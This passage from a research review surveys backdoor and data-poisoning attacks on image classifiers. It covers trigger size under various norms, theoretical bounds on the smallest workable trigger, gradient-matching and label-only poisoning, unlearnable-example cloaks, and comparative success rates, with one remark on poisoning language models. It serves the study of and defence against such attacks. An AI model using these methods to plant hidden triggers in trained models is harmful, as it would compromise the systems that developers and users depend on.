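The customer in that scenario never sees the training images, so the attacker has little reason to keep the changes to them small. The limit matters mainly at test time, when the customer might notice a strange input. The same is true in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019), where the attacker sells model training as an online service and wants to get triggered inputs past the client's administrators. Both attacks still use the same small trigger in training as at test time, so they formally count as bounded in both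 phases.

A second attack by Chen and colleagues came closer to limiting only the test input. The trigger was one photograph, for example of the attacker's own face. They added five slightly noisy copies of it to the training set under another person's name. At test time, the model had to accept as that person any version of the photograph in which no colour value differed by more than 5 steps. The poisons were new pictures, so there was no original training image from which to measure ε_f. The 5 steps allowed for differences between cameras and were not meant to hide the attack.

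### Which norm suits which trigger?

The kind of trigger largely determines which norm gives a useful description of its size.

| Trigger | What happens to the image | Useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | New pixels replace old ones in a small area | ℓ0, or the share of the image covered |
| Blended image | A second picture shows through | Blend ratio, which caps ℓ∞ |
| Fixed noise | Every image receives the same faint pattern | ℓ∞ |
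| Per-image noise | Each image receives its own faint pattern | ℓ∞, with a cap that holds for every image |
| Hidden message | The last binary digit of colour values changes | ℓ∞, at most 1/255 |
| Warp | Parts of the image shift slightly | No ℓp norm |
| Physical object | The scene in front of the camera changes | No ℓp norm |
| Semantic edit | A generative model alters an attribute of the subject | No ℓp norm |

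Li and colleagues describe two methods. One, the hidden message, is for an attacker who wants to use a particular text or logo. The other searches for a trigger that strongly activates chosen parts of the network, with a penalty on the trigger's ℓp norm. The penalty tends to keep the trigger small but sets no maximum.

Norms overstate the size of a warp. If a picture has a sharp edge between black and white, shifting it by one pixel turns some black pixels white. The ℓ∞ norm of the change is then 1, as large as for a bright patch, though a viewer might notice nothing. Doan and colleagues observed this mismatch in WaNet, an earlier attack that bends images slightly. Its images were harder to spot than those of older attacks but differed from the originals by a relatively large amount.

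When the trigger is a physical object, there is usually no original image to measure the change against. A photograph of someone in sunglasses is not an altered copy of a photograph without them, and its pixels depend on the light, the angle and the distance. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, therefore limited only the changes to the poisoned training photographs. They collected 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers, many wearing accessories, and used gradient matching to alter photographs of one person slightly so that they carried features of another person in sunglasses.

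With 10% of the target person's photographs altered by up to 16/255, the sunglasses worked at least 97.8% of the time for each of five pairs of people. Under the same limits, a tennis ball next to a cat made an animal classifier choose the target species between 10.3% and 36.3% of the time. Dao and colleagues suggest that sunglasses cover features important for recognising a face, whereas a ball leaves the cat fully visible. For one pair, the sunglasses caused the desired mistake 26% of the time even before any poisoning, perhaps because the target person wore similar glasses.

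Yang, Huang and colleagues had the same measurement problem with BAAT, an attack that makes semantic edits to images. They listed it separately from the norm-bounded attacks and gave no result for a trigger 1.5 times as strong, because BAAT adds no noise that could be multiplied.

### Which inputs go to which label?

The attacker also decides which test images the trigger should affect and what label each should receive. Doan and colleagues describe the second choice with a function η, which takes an image's true label y and returns the label that the attacker wants. Three patterns are common:

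- In a one-to-one attack, the trigger turns one source class into one target class. Sleeper Agent and the attacks of Saha and Dao are of this kind.
- In an all-to-one attack, every class goes to the same target, so η(y) = c for a fixed label c.
- In an all-to-all attack, each class goes to the next one on the list, so η(y) = (y + 1) mod |C|, where |C| is the number of classes.

The choice of source and target classes is separate from the size of either change. In Souri and colleagues' formula, the attacker can average over every source class instead of one, or replace the fixed target label y_t with a label η(y) that depends on the true class, without changing the limits on the training-data change δ or the trigger p. Gu and colleagues, for instance, used a single-pixel mark for all 90 one-to-one attacks on handwritten digits.

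In practice, the choice of mapping still depends on the trigger. Dao and colleagues argue that all-to-one attacks are poorly suited to physical triggers such as sunglasses, because ordinary users wearing the same sunglasses would set off the backdoor and report it. Even their one-to-one attacks sometimes went off for people or objects the attacker had not chosen.

The mapping also changes what a success rate means. Yang, Huang and colleagues scored a one-to-one attack only on images of its source class, so a 90% rate for such an attack may be based on a tenth of the dataset or less.

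### Forcing different attacks into one bound

Comparing a free patch with faint noise is difficult, because the patch has an advantage at test time that no ε records. Yu and colleagues dealt with this by compressing every trigger into the same ℓ∞ limit. If t(x) is the original trigger for image x, the compressed one is

the t that minimises ‖F(x + t) − F(x + t(x))‖, subject to ‖t‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here F is a network that extracts features from the image. The result is a faint pattern that matches the patch's effect on those features as closely as possible. To compensate for the tighter limit, the new trigger may cover the whole image. This puts all the attacks on the same scale, but it also changes them, since an attacker can't stick a faint full-image pattern on a road sign. Turner and colleagues' attack succeeded 96% of the time in its own setting and 23% after compression.

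Souri and colleagues had made their own comparison three years earlier. They limited the changes to the poisoned training images to 16/255 but set no limit on the patch added at test time. To meet the limit, they made the perturbations in Turner and colleagues' attack more transparent. Both comparisons used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network and a poisoning rate of 1%.

| Attack | Limit on the poison only (Souri and colleagues) | Limit on poison and trigger (Yu and colleagues) |
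|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 2.78% | 23% |
| Saha and colleagues | 3.50% | 75% |
| Sleeper Agent | 78.84% | 61% or 70%, in different tables |

Two of the three attacks did far better in the stricter test, even though a stricter limit should make an attack weaker. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because Yu and colleagues count test images that already belong to the target class, which gives even a useless trigger about 10%. The compressed triggers could also spread over the whole image, and the two teams built their poisons with different networks. Neither paper measures the effect of each difference separately.

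## How small can a trigger be and still work?

A backdoor works only if the model can distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones, so the smallest usable trigger depends on the clean data. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) derived this dependence in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* for triggers that make the same change to every input. They found that a trigger of any size can work if clean data never varies in some direction. Otherwise the trigger needs a minimum ℓ2 size, which grows very slowly with the size of the training set.

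### The statistical model

The model has two labels, 0 and 1, and each input X is a list of numbers. The attacker chooses a trigger η, a list of the same length, and takes 0 as the target label. With probability ρ, the attacker replaces a training example (X, Y) with (X + η, 0), so ρ is the poisoning rate. The victim therefore trains on examples from a mixture of two distributions,

μ_poi = (1 − ρ)·μ_cl + ρ·μ_bd,

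where μ_cl describes clean examples and μ_bd describes triggered examples with label 0. In Rose and Oprea's notation, ε_f and ε_te both equal ‖η‖₂, because the same change appears in training and at test time.

The victim's model estimates the probability that an input has label 1. Its "risk" is the average penalty for the gap between that estimate and the correct probability. On triggered inputs, the attacker's preferred answer of 0 counts as correct. Write r_cl and r_bd for the poisoned model's risks on clean and triggered inputs, and r* for the risk on clean inputs of a model trained on clean data. An attack succeeds if, as the number of training examples n grows,

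max(r_cl, r_bd) ≤ constant × r*.

As the amount of data grows, this standard becomes stricter than a fixed attack success rate, because r* shrinks towards zero. An attack that always failed on 1% of triggered inputs would eventually count as unsuccessful.

The attacker's main obstacle is overlap between clean and triggered examples. Suppose that, in some region, clean examples with label 1 and triggered examples with label 0 are equally common in the training set. The best estimate of the probability of label 1 there is 50%, which is wrong for both groups. The attacker therefore wants the trigger η to move inputs to a region where clean examples are rare.

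To measure the overlap, let h(t) be the share of a class's clean examples that lie at least a distance t from the class average, measured along the trigger's direction. (If the two classes differ, h(t) is the larger share.) For squared-error loss, Wang and colleagues' upper bounds become

r_cl ≤ [r_poi + C·h(‖η‖₂/4)] / (1 − ρ)

r_bd ≤ [r_poi + C·h(‖η‖₂/4)] / ρ.

Here C is a constant and r_poi is the model's risk on the poisoned mixture it trained on. More data usually reduces r_poi but leaves the h term unchanged. The h term is smaller when the trigger is larger or points in a direction in which the clean data is tightly packed. The guarantee weakens for triggered inputs when the poisoning rate is low and for clean inputs when it is high.

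The upper bounds require the trigger to be large enough compared with the distance between the class averages, unless it is perpendicular to the line joining them. Wang and colleagues also proved lower bounds, which show that the errors cannot vanish while clean examples remain common where triggered examples land.

### When clean data varies in every direction

Their next result assumes that each class follows a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional form of the bell curve, with some variation in every direction. It also assumes that the clean model's risk falls in proportion to n^(−γ) for some positive γ. The attacker's best direction is then the one with the least variance. Along that direction, there are two constants, c₁ < c₂, such that

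- the attack succeeds if ‖η‖₂² ≥ c₂ ln n
- the attack fails if ‖η‖₂² ≤ c₁ ln n.

The theorem leaves sizes between these limits undecided.

The logarithm comes from the shape of the bell curve. If σ is the least variance, the share of examples beyond a distance of ‖η‖₂/4 falls roughly as exp(−‖η‖₂²/32σ). For the attack to succeed, this share must fall at least as fast as n^(−γ). Taking logarithms gives

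‖η‖₂² ≥ 32σγ ln n,

so the required size grows like √(ln n). The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9 and that of 1,000,000 is about 13.8, exactly twice as much. Going from a thousand training examples to a million therefore raises the required trigger size by a factor of only √2, or about 41%. The variance matters much more. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, a trigger a tenth of the size is enough.

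The required trigger size grows with the dataset because the standard for success becomes stricter as the clean model improves. At a fixed poisoning rate, extra data does not make a given trigger harder to learn, so an attacker who only wants a 95% success rate would not need a larger trigger for a larger dataset.

Wang and colleagues illustrated the theory with a two-dimensional simulation. They centred the two classes at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with a variance of 3 horizontally and 1/2 vertically. They poisoned 20% of 100 training examples, using triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five different angles. Longer triggers reduced the errors on both clean and triggered inputs. The error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger pointed straight up or down, at right angles to the line between the classes. A trigger of length 3 covers about 4.2 standard deviations in that direction but only 1.7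 horizontally.

### When clean data leaves a direction unused

There is no minimum trigger size if the clean data doesn't vary in some direction. Suppose all clean examples lie on a horizontal line, with label 0 on the right and label 1 on the left. The attacker copies some of them, moves the copies slightly above the line and labels them 0. A flexible enough classifier can keep its old boundary on the line and give label 0 to everything above the line. No clean example lies there, so h is zero at every positive distance, and Wang and colleagues' theorem guarantees success for a shift of any size.

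They argue that this explains why invisible triggers can work, since high-dimensional data such as images often occupies only a small part of the available space. For example, if a pixel in the dark corner of an MNIST image is black in every clean image, making it even slightly grey gives it a value that it never has in the clean data.

Wang and colleagues then tested patches of different brightness on a ResNet image classifier, poisoning 5% of the training images. They used 2×2 patches on MNIST and 3×3 patches on CIFAR-10, always in the bottom right corner. They call the attack success rate "backdoor accuracy".

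| Pixel value of the patch (0 to 255) | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, backdoor accuracy | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

On MNIST, where the corner is black, the pixel value equals the size of the change. A pixel value of 1 gives an ℓ2 size of about 0.008 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the attack still worked 72% of the time. That rate is high for such a faint mark but well below what the theorem guarantees for a trigger of any size. The theorem describes what happens as the dataset grows without limit, so a trigger can still be too small for a particular dataset and training run.

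The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret because the patch replaces the original pixels instead of adding to them. On a mid-grey background of 120, an almost black patch with value 1 changes each colour value by 119, whereas a patch with value 30 changes each by only 90. Raising the patch value from 1 to 30 therefore reduces the ℓ2 size of the change from about 2.4 to 1.8, yet backdoor accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.99. One possible reason is that photographs often have nearly black corners already. The experiment shows that brighter patches worked better, but not that larger changes did.

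### The model also needs room for the backdoor

Unused space in the data helps an attacker only if the model can learn a separate rule for it. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) measures this ability as memorization capacity, the number of extra sets of inputs that a type of model can label in any way the attacker likes while still labelling clean data correctly. In the paper's framework, which has two labels and a learner that fits its training set perfectly, a backdoor is possible exactly when this capacity is at least 1 for the triggers available to the attacker.

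For example, if a linear classifier takes inputs made of d numbers and the clean data fills only an s-dimensional part of that space, the capacity is at least d − s. If images with 3,072 colour values occupied only 2,000 dimensions, it would be at least 1,072. When d is large enough compared with s, even a random trigger works with high probability, so the attacker does not need to know which directions are unused. A linear classifier has zero capacity if the clean data fills a solid convex region, such as a ball, in all d dimensions. More flexible models can have spare capacity even when clean data covers the whole space.

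Memorization capacity indicates whether a backdoor can exist, but not how large its trigger must be. Another of Manoj and Blum's results does concern trigger size. Suppose a linear classifier computes a score w·x, and its learner requires scores of at least 1 for one class and at most −1 for the other. A classifier's margin is the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. Let m be the largest margin that any linear classifier can achieve on the clean data, and suppose the learner can only use weights with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1/m.

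A trigger of size m or less can change the score by at most ‖w‖₂·‖η‖₂ ≤ 1, but moving an input from one class to the other requires a change of at least 2. Given enough clean and poisoned examples, this learner therefore cannot fit the whole training set. A tiny trigger works only if the model can react sharply to tiny changes. Wang and colleagues' theorem for unused directions does not limit how sharply the model may react, and it assumes that the poisoned data is about as easy to learn as the clean data.

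### What the theory leaves out

Wang and colleagues' model has several other simplifications. Every input receives the same η, which excludes warps and noise tailored to each image. The model has two classes and an attacker who changes labels, although Wang and colleagues outline how to extend the analysis to more classes and to clean-label attacks. The poisoning rate stays fixed as the dataset grows, so the theorems do not cover an attacker whose number of poisoned images stays at, for example, 50 regardless of the dataset's size. The theorems also assume that clean examples become rarer with distance from their class average, which may not describe raw pixels well.

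The trigger also has the same strength in training as at test time. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, dropped this assumption. They fixed the test-time trigger and varied only its training strength, a. For a linear model with squared-error loss, the weight that the model learns to put on the trigger's direction is approximately

A·a / (B + D·a²),

where A, B and D are positive constants that depend on the data and the poisoning rate. This expression rises at first, peaks at a = √(B/D) and then falls. A very faint training trigger teaches the model little. A very strong one makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that a small weight is enough, and a weaker trigger at test time then has too little effect on the score.

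Flynn and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet-18 trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, with a 2×2 trigger and 5% of the training set poisoned. Attack success peaked at an intermediate training strength, while clean accuracy kept rising with strength, much as it did with brighter patches in Wang and colleagues' table. Both teams also identify the direction with the least variance as the best one, and Flynn and colleagues proved this for the squared-error model.

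These results are compatible with the theorem that larger triggers work better, because Wang and colleagues enlarge the training and test triggers together. The results may also help explain why training strengths of 4/255 and 10/255 worked equally well against the same test-time strength in *Checkerboard*'s CIFAR-10 experiments, since the two strengths could easily fall on opposite sides of a peak in effectiveness.

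### Measured success at different sizes

In experiments, an attack's success rate often drops sharply once the trigger gets too small. Abad and colleagues tested square patches 4%, 6% and 8% as wide as the image in a 2023 paper on trigger characteristics. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned, enlarging a black patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the success rate against a ResNet from 40% to more than 90%, although the larger patch covered only 0.64% of the image's area.

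Abad and colleagues started from pretrained networks and, in most cases, retrained little more than the last layer. This probably made small triggers harder to learn. They concluded that backdoors work better when more of the network is trainable. When they froze all but the last layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, the attack success rate was close to 0%. Gu and colleagues' single-pixel trigger was only 3.6% as wide as an MNIST digit and almost never failed, although they poisoned a larger share of the training set.

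Colour and position could matter as much as size. Black patches did poorly in the corners of MNIST images, which are already black, while white ones worked. Black and white patches of 4% or 6% mostly failed in the middle of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. But the middle was the best place on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because the subjects of those photographs are often off-centre.

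In 2024, Yu and colleagues compared five kinds of faint noise covering the whole image, under two ℓ∞ bounds. Their clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 poisoned 1% of the images. As in their other comparison, a trigger that had no effect would score about 10%.

| Kind of noise | Success at 16/255 | Success at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, the same for every image | 12% | 99% |
| Adversarial, the same for every image | 51% | 92% |
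| Adversarial, different for each image | 22% | 80% |
| Shortcut noise | 30% | 93% |
| Yu and colleagues' combination of adversarial and shortcut noise | 93% | 99% |

Random noise went from nearly useless to nearly perfect when the bound doubled. At 16/255, however, success ranged from 12% to 93% depending on the pattern, so ε alone gives little indication of whether an attack will work. Yu and colleagues saw the same sharp rise when they limited the number of changes instead of their size. Random noise succeeded 59% of the time with an ℓ0 bound of 200 and 94% of the time with a bound of 300.

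Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *A4O*, gradually weakened three other kinds of trigger: a warp, a blended noise pattern and a sharpening filter. Success fell for all three, steeply once the trigger became very weak. With a blend ratio of 0.005, which changes a colour value by at most 1.3 steps out of 255, the noise pattern succeeded only 10.62% of the time on CIFAR-10 but 99.59% of the time on CelebA, a set of face photographs. With all three weakened triggers combined in each poisoned image, the attack succeeded 99.96% of the time on CIFAR-10. A separate limit on each kind of change would not account for their combined effect.

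Attacks on object detectors, which locate and name the objects in an image, also differ in how large a trigger they need. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) compares several methods on pictures of vehicles. One method's success rate fell from 0.43 to 0.06 when the trigger's size setting was cut to a tenth, while the paper's own method still reached 0.75 at the smaller setting.

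Larger triggers don't always work better, even when the training and test versions match. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) used a patch of mud on the road as the trigger to attack a model that finds lane markings for self-driving cars. The success rate rose from 32.15% with a 10×10 patch to 74.19% with a 40×40 patch, then fell to 70.62% at 50×50. Similarly, *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) found that a 50×50 patch did more damage than a 40×40 or 60×60 one to a model that sorts images into groups without labels. Both papers suggest that an oversized patch disrupts the rest of the image. Wang and colleagues' theory doesn't account for either result, since it treats a trigger as a shift in the input that hides nothing.

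### Noise, blur and compression

Most of these measurements used exact digital copies of the triggered images. In practice, a camera may add noise, or a website may resize and compress the picture before the model receives it. Vu and colleagues call triggers extremely sensitive to scaling and corruption, but *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as largely insensitive to random noise and blurring, and uses that stability to detect poisoned training images.

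Both descriptions can be right for different triggers. Suppose someone adds independent random noise with standard deviation s to every colour value, and a simple linear detector tests for the trigger. The noise along the trigger's direction also has standard deviation s, however many values the image contains, so the trigger stands out by ‖η‖₂/s standard deviations. The next table uses s = 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale.

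| Trigger | ℓ2 size | Standard deviations above the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch, black to white, in colour | ≈ 5.2 | 52 |
| Every colour value in a 32×32 image moved by 8/255 | ≈ 1.7 | 17 |
| 2×2 patch with pixel value 1 on a black MNIST corner | ≈ 0.008 | 0.08 |

A pattern can therefore be very faint at each pixel and still remain detectable under random noise, as long as it covers enough of the image and the model has learned to use all of it, whereas the same noise would hide the faintest MNIST patch.

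Blur removes fine detail systematically. If a trigger lightens and darkens neighbouring pixels by equal amounts, as in *Checkerboard*, the changes cancel out in the average of any 2×2 block. JPEG compression also discards fine detail and rounds off much of what remains, so it would probably destroy a message hidden in the last binary digit of each colour value.

Yu and colleagues tested eight clean-label attacks after filtering out the fine detail in the images, with triggers limited to 16/255. Success rates fell to between 12% and 37%. The filter reduced their own attack's success rate from 93% to 28%, and data augmentation, in which the developer randomly alters images during training, reduced it to 40%. When they redesigned the attack to withstand these defences, its success rate recovered to 62% against the filter and 66% against augmentation.

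An attacker can also make the trigger stronger than it needs to be on an unprocessed image. Vu and colleagues looked for the weakest version of each trigger that worked more than 90% of the time, then multiplied its strength by 5/3 to protect it against image processing.

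## How do the number of altered examples and the size of each alteration trade off?

An attacker who can rewrite training examples freely may need only a handful. In one attack on face recognition, Chen and colleagues used five noisy copies of one photograph, labeled with the wrong name. An attacker limited to small changes usually has to alter more examples. How many more depends on the attack's goal, who controls the labels and how the victim trains the model.

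### A few examples

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular bag. Without any limits, the attacker would add a picture of that bag to the training set with the label "safe". A person checking the data might catch the wrong label, so the paper studies an attacker who can only make slight changes to a small number of correctly labelled images.

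Their method was gradient matching, which Souri and colleagues later adapted for backdoors. Write g_t for the direction in which training on the mislabelled bag would push the model's parameters, and g_p for the combined direction in which the altered images push them. The attacker looks for the poison perturbations δᵢ that minimise

1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖), subject to ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε.

This expression is zero when the two directions are the same. If the attacker can alter only one image, with no bound on the size of the change, the best choice is a copy of the target. A tight bound rules out the copy, so the attacker has to imitate its effect with many images that still look like ordinary members of their class.

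Geiping and colleagues changed 0.05% of ImageNet's training images by at most 8/255. A ResNet-18 newly trained on the altered dataset gave the target image the attacker's label 80% of the time. They tested ten target images and trained one model for each. They also altered 0.1% of the images by up to 32/255 and uploaded the dataset to a Google service that trains models without revealing how. The attacker's label was among the model's top five predictions in all five training runs, but came first in only one.

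The attack is harder than the 0.05% rate suggests, because every altered image comes from the class that the attacker wants the model to choose, and an average ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the dataset. To get an otter classified as a Labrador, for example, the attacker has to alter about half of the Labrador photographs.

Schwarzschild and colleagues checked how much of a class one website might supply. They searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source contributed 5 to 14 images, depending on the class. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, an attacker who controlled 10% of one class would control 0.01% of the whole dataset, a fifth of the rate in the ImageNet test.

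### Every example, changed slightly

Recent attacks that aim to make a neural network fail on everything usually alter the whole training set. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) add noise that minimizes the training loss, so the model has almost nothing left to learn from each image. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) instead add noise that maximizes a clean model's loss, and keep the original labels.

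The table gives Fowl and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%.

| Change to every training image | Limit (ℓ∞) | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 8/255 | 90.52% |
| Loss-minimising noise (Huang and colleagues) | 8/255 | 19.85% |
| Loss-maximising noise (Fowl and colleagues) | 4/255 | 40.14% |
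| Loss-maximising noise (Fowl and colleagues) | 8/255 | 6.25% |

The last score is worse than guessing because the model has learned consistent mistakes. If the noise gives dog photographs some features that networks associate with cats, the model learns to label those features "dog" and later labels real cats as dogs. The model fitted 99.99% of the altered training images but classified only 6.16% of the same images correctly without the noise. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled each altered image with the class whose features its noise had added, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

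Huang and colleagues found that loss-maximising noise computed separately for each image did not stop a network from learning, but Fowl and colleagues later found that it could. The results may differ because Fowl and colleagues computed the noise in 250 steps rather than 20 and prepared it for data augmentation.

The damage largely disappears if the developer also has some clean data. With loss-maximising noise on 90% of CIFAR-10 and none on the other 10%, accuracy was 85.34%. Training on the clean 10% alone gave 82.30%, so the altered images even helped a little. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with their own noise on 80% of the images: 86.85% with all the data and 84.30% with only the clean part. (Adversarial training also restores much of the accuracy.)

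The effect therefore depends on the share of a class that carries the noise. When Huang and colleagues altered all the bird images in CIFAR-10 and no others, the model failed to recognise birds but did well on the other nine classes. In a test on face photographs, they altered all the training images of 50 people in a dataset of 10,575. The model recognised those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. But it could still tell fairly well whether two photographs showed the same person from that group, because it had learned how to compare faces in general from the other people's images.

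### Cloaks that protect pictures

Huang and colleagues designed their noise for people who don't want companies to train models on their photographs. In this threat model, the person who uploads a selfie is the attacker and the company that collects it is the victim. Researchers often call such protective noise a cloak. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) cites versions for music, medical images, text and graphs.

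A saboteur keeps changes small to avoid being noticed, whereas someone who cloaks a picture can do so openly and keeps them small so that the picture is still usable, for example as a profile photograph. The acceptable amount of noise is then partly a matter of taste. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), Glaze, a tool for artists, moves an artwork's internal representation towards a different style while keeping the visible difference below a threshold that the user sets.

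*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) surveys cloaks that protect artists' styles or people's identities from image generators. Both kinds also have to survive compression and other processing by websites, as well as deliberate attempts to remove them. Later analyses of Glaze found that its patterns recur from image to image, which makes them easier to remove with a model trained for that purpose.

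By 2026, removing the protection no longer required a specialised model. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose image-editing models against six protection schemes in eight case studies. The models removed the protection without being adapted to the scheme, and outperformed specialised removal methods in all four comparisons. More capable models generally removed more. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to design cloaks that would resist their method, but failed.

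The tests covered watermarks, marks for tracing misuse, and protections against deepfakes and style imitation, so the result does not directly apply to noise that stops a classifier from learning. But the argument about timing applies to any cloak, because the owner of a picture can protect it only once, before publishing it, while someone who has copied it can wait for better tools.

### Labels changed, images untouched

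A backdoor attack can also leave the training images unchanged. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) planted backdoors by changing only labels, as a group of dishonest workers on a labelling platform might do. The trigger appears only at test time. In Rose and Oprea's notation, ε_f is 0 and ε_l is 1, while ε_te depends on the trigger.

A model can learn to react to a trigger it has never seen because training on well-chosen wrong labels can change its parameters in much the same way as training on images with the trigger. Jha and colleagues first trained models on an ordinary backdoored dataset and saved their parameters along the way. They then searched for labels that would make clean images produce similar parameter changes. If θ are the parameters before a training step, θ′ those after a step that includes triggered images, and φ′ those after a step on clean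 images with new labels, the search minimises

‖θ′ − φ′‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖².

The search produces fractional labels, such as 70% "truck" and 30% "deer". The attacker then picks the images whose fractional labels point most strongly to a wrong class and relabels them as that class.

On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 changed labels (2% of the training set), a faint striped trigger succeeded 99.4% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 90.68%. A trigger with a black-and-white patch in each corner needed 300 changed labels to reach 95.3%. But a trigger that altered just three pixels succeeded 21.2% of the time with 1,000 labels and 29.9% with 1,500.

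These figures are for an attacker who will use the trigger only on trucks. The attack was weaker when the trigger had to work on every class. The choice of images also matters. Jha and colleagues needed about ten times as many changes when they picked truck images at random and gave them the target label. A single dishonest worker who sees only a small part of the dataset might never be asked to label the images the attack needs.

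Label changes can also be small. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the predictions of a "teacher" model, which are probabilities for each class. An attacker who controls the teacher can shift these probabilities instead of replacing the whole label. When Jha and colleagues trained a student on an ordinary backdoored teacher, the trigger worked on the student only 0.2% of the time. A version of their attack designed for probabilities did pass on the backdoor, and it gave a better balance between attack success and clean accuracy than whole-label changes.

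### Four attacks under the same conditions

The attacks above differ in their goals, so their success rates can't be compared directly. Schwarzschild and colleagues tried to compare four attacks more fairly, all of which limit changes to the training images and keep the labels. Two of them, feature collision (Shafahi and colleagues) and convex polytope (2019), target a single test image. Feature collision moves each poison's internal representation onto the target's, while convex polytope surrounds the target's representation with those of several poisons. The other two are the clean-label backdoor of Turner and colleagues and the hidden-trigger backdoor of Saha and colleagues.

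They first recreated each attack's original test on CIFAR-10, but with more random variation. They averaged each result over 100 trials, and for each trial they randomly chose one of ten pretrained models, a target image, and the class and images to alter. Earlier papers had often used only a few trials or a fixed pair of classes, such as frogs and aeroplanes.

They then changed one part of the setup at a time. In the table, "ordinary training" means training with the standard optimiser for image classifiers, data augmentation and rescaled colour values.

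| Attack | Altered images | Original limit (ℓ∞) | Original setup | Ordinary training | Limit of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 | None | 92% | 51% | 7% |
| Convex polytope | 5 | 25.5/255 | 88% | 19% | 80% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 500 | 16/255 | 86% | 1% | 10% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 | 16/255 | 69% | 11% | 59% |

(For convex polytope under ordinary training, the main text of the paper gives 19.09% and the appendix 12%.)

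All four attacks did worse with a limit of 8/255. Feature collision and the clean-label backdoor almost stopped working. The other two lost only 8 and 10 percentage points, which could be chance with 100 trials per result. Ordinary training harmed those two attacks far more than the tighter limit did.

Other realistic changes also reduced the attacks' success. When the victim used a different network from the attacker's, feature collision succeeded 4% of the time and convex polytope 16%. Flipping the target image from left to right reduced feature collision's success to 7% and convex polytope's to 40%. An attacker who wants a real car to go unrecognised can't rely on the camera taking the exact photograph they planned for.

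Some of the images that the original papers called "clean-label" were visibly distorted. One feature-collision poison, made from a cat photo, was no longer recognisable. That attack has no norm bound, and the recreated version starts by overlaying the target image at 30% opacity, which alone can change a colour value by up to 76 steps out of 255. The convex polytope attack has a limit of 25.5 steps, a tenth of the full range, but one of its aeroplane images was still covered in obvious noise. A person might still label some of these images correctly, but would be unlikely to think they were unaltered photographs.

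### Percentages and counts

Researchers usually state an attacker's budget as a poisoning rate. To test whether the rate alone predicts success, Schwarzschild and colleagues held it at 1% and enlarged the dataset from 500 images to all 50,000.

| Altered images / training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
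| 50 / 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 200 / 20,000 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 300 / 30,000 | 72% | 55% | 30% | 59% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

The rate does not determine success, since the columns are not all roughly constant. Convex polytope went from the best of the four attacks to the worst, and the clean-label backdoor went from the worst to the best. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore reject the rate as a basis for comparing attacks tested on datasets of different sizes.

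The number of altered images alone also doesn't determine how strong an attack is, because the convex polytope attack got weaker as that number rose from 5 to 500. A useful description needs to include both the number of altered examples and the size of the dataset. In later experiments on language models, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the dataset. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) cites theoretical work from 2021 and 2022 on how dataset size affects the number of changes a learner can tolerate.

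Definitions of the poisoning rate also vary. In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) divide the number of poisoned images by the number of clean ones instead of by the total. One poisoned image for every ten clean ones is a rate of 10% by their definition but 9.1% of the training set.

In another experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the dataset at 2,500 images and the limit at 8/255, and changed only the number of altered images. Feature collision succeeded 22% of the time with 25 altered images, 59% with 100 and 93% with 250. Altering more images can therefore make up for a tight limit, although 250 was every image of the altered class in the dataset. Convex polytope's success rate rose only from 33% to 49%, and neither backdoor attack exceeded 10%, however many images were altered.

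### The standard benchmark and later tests

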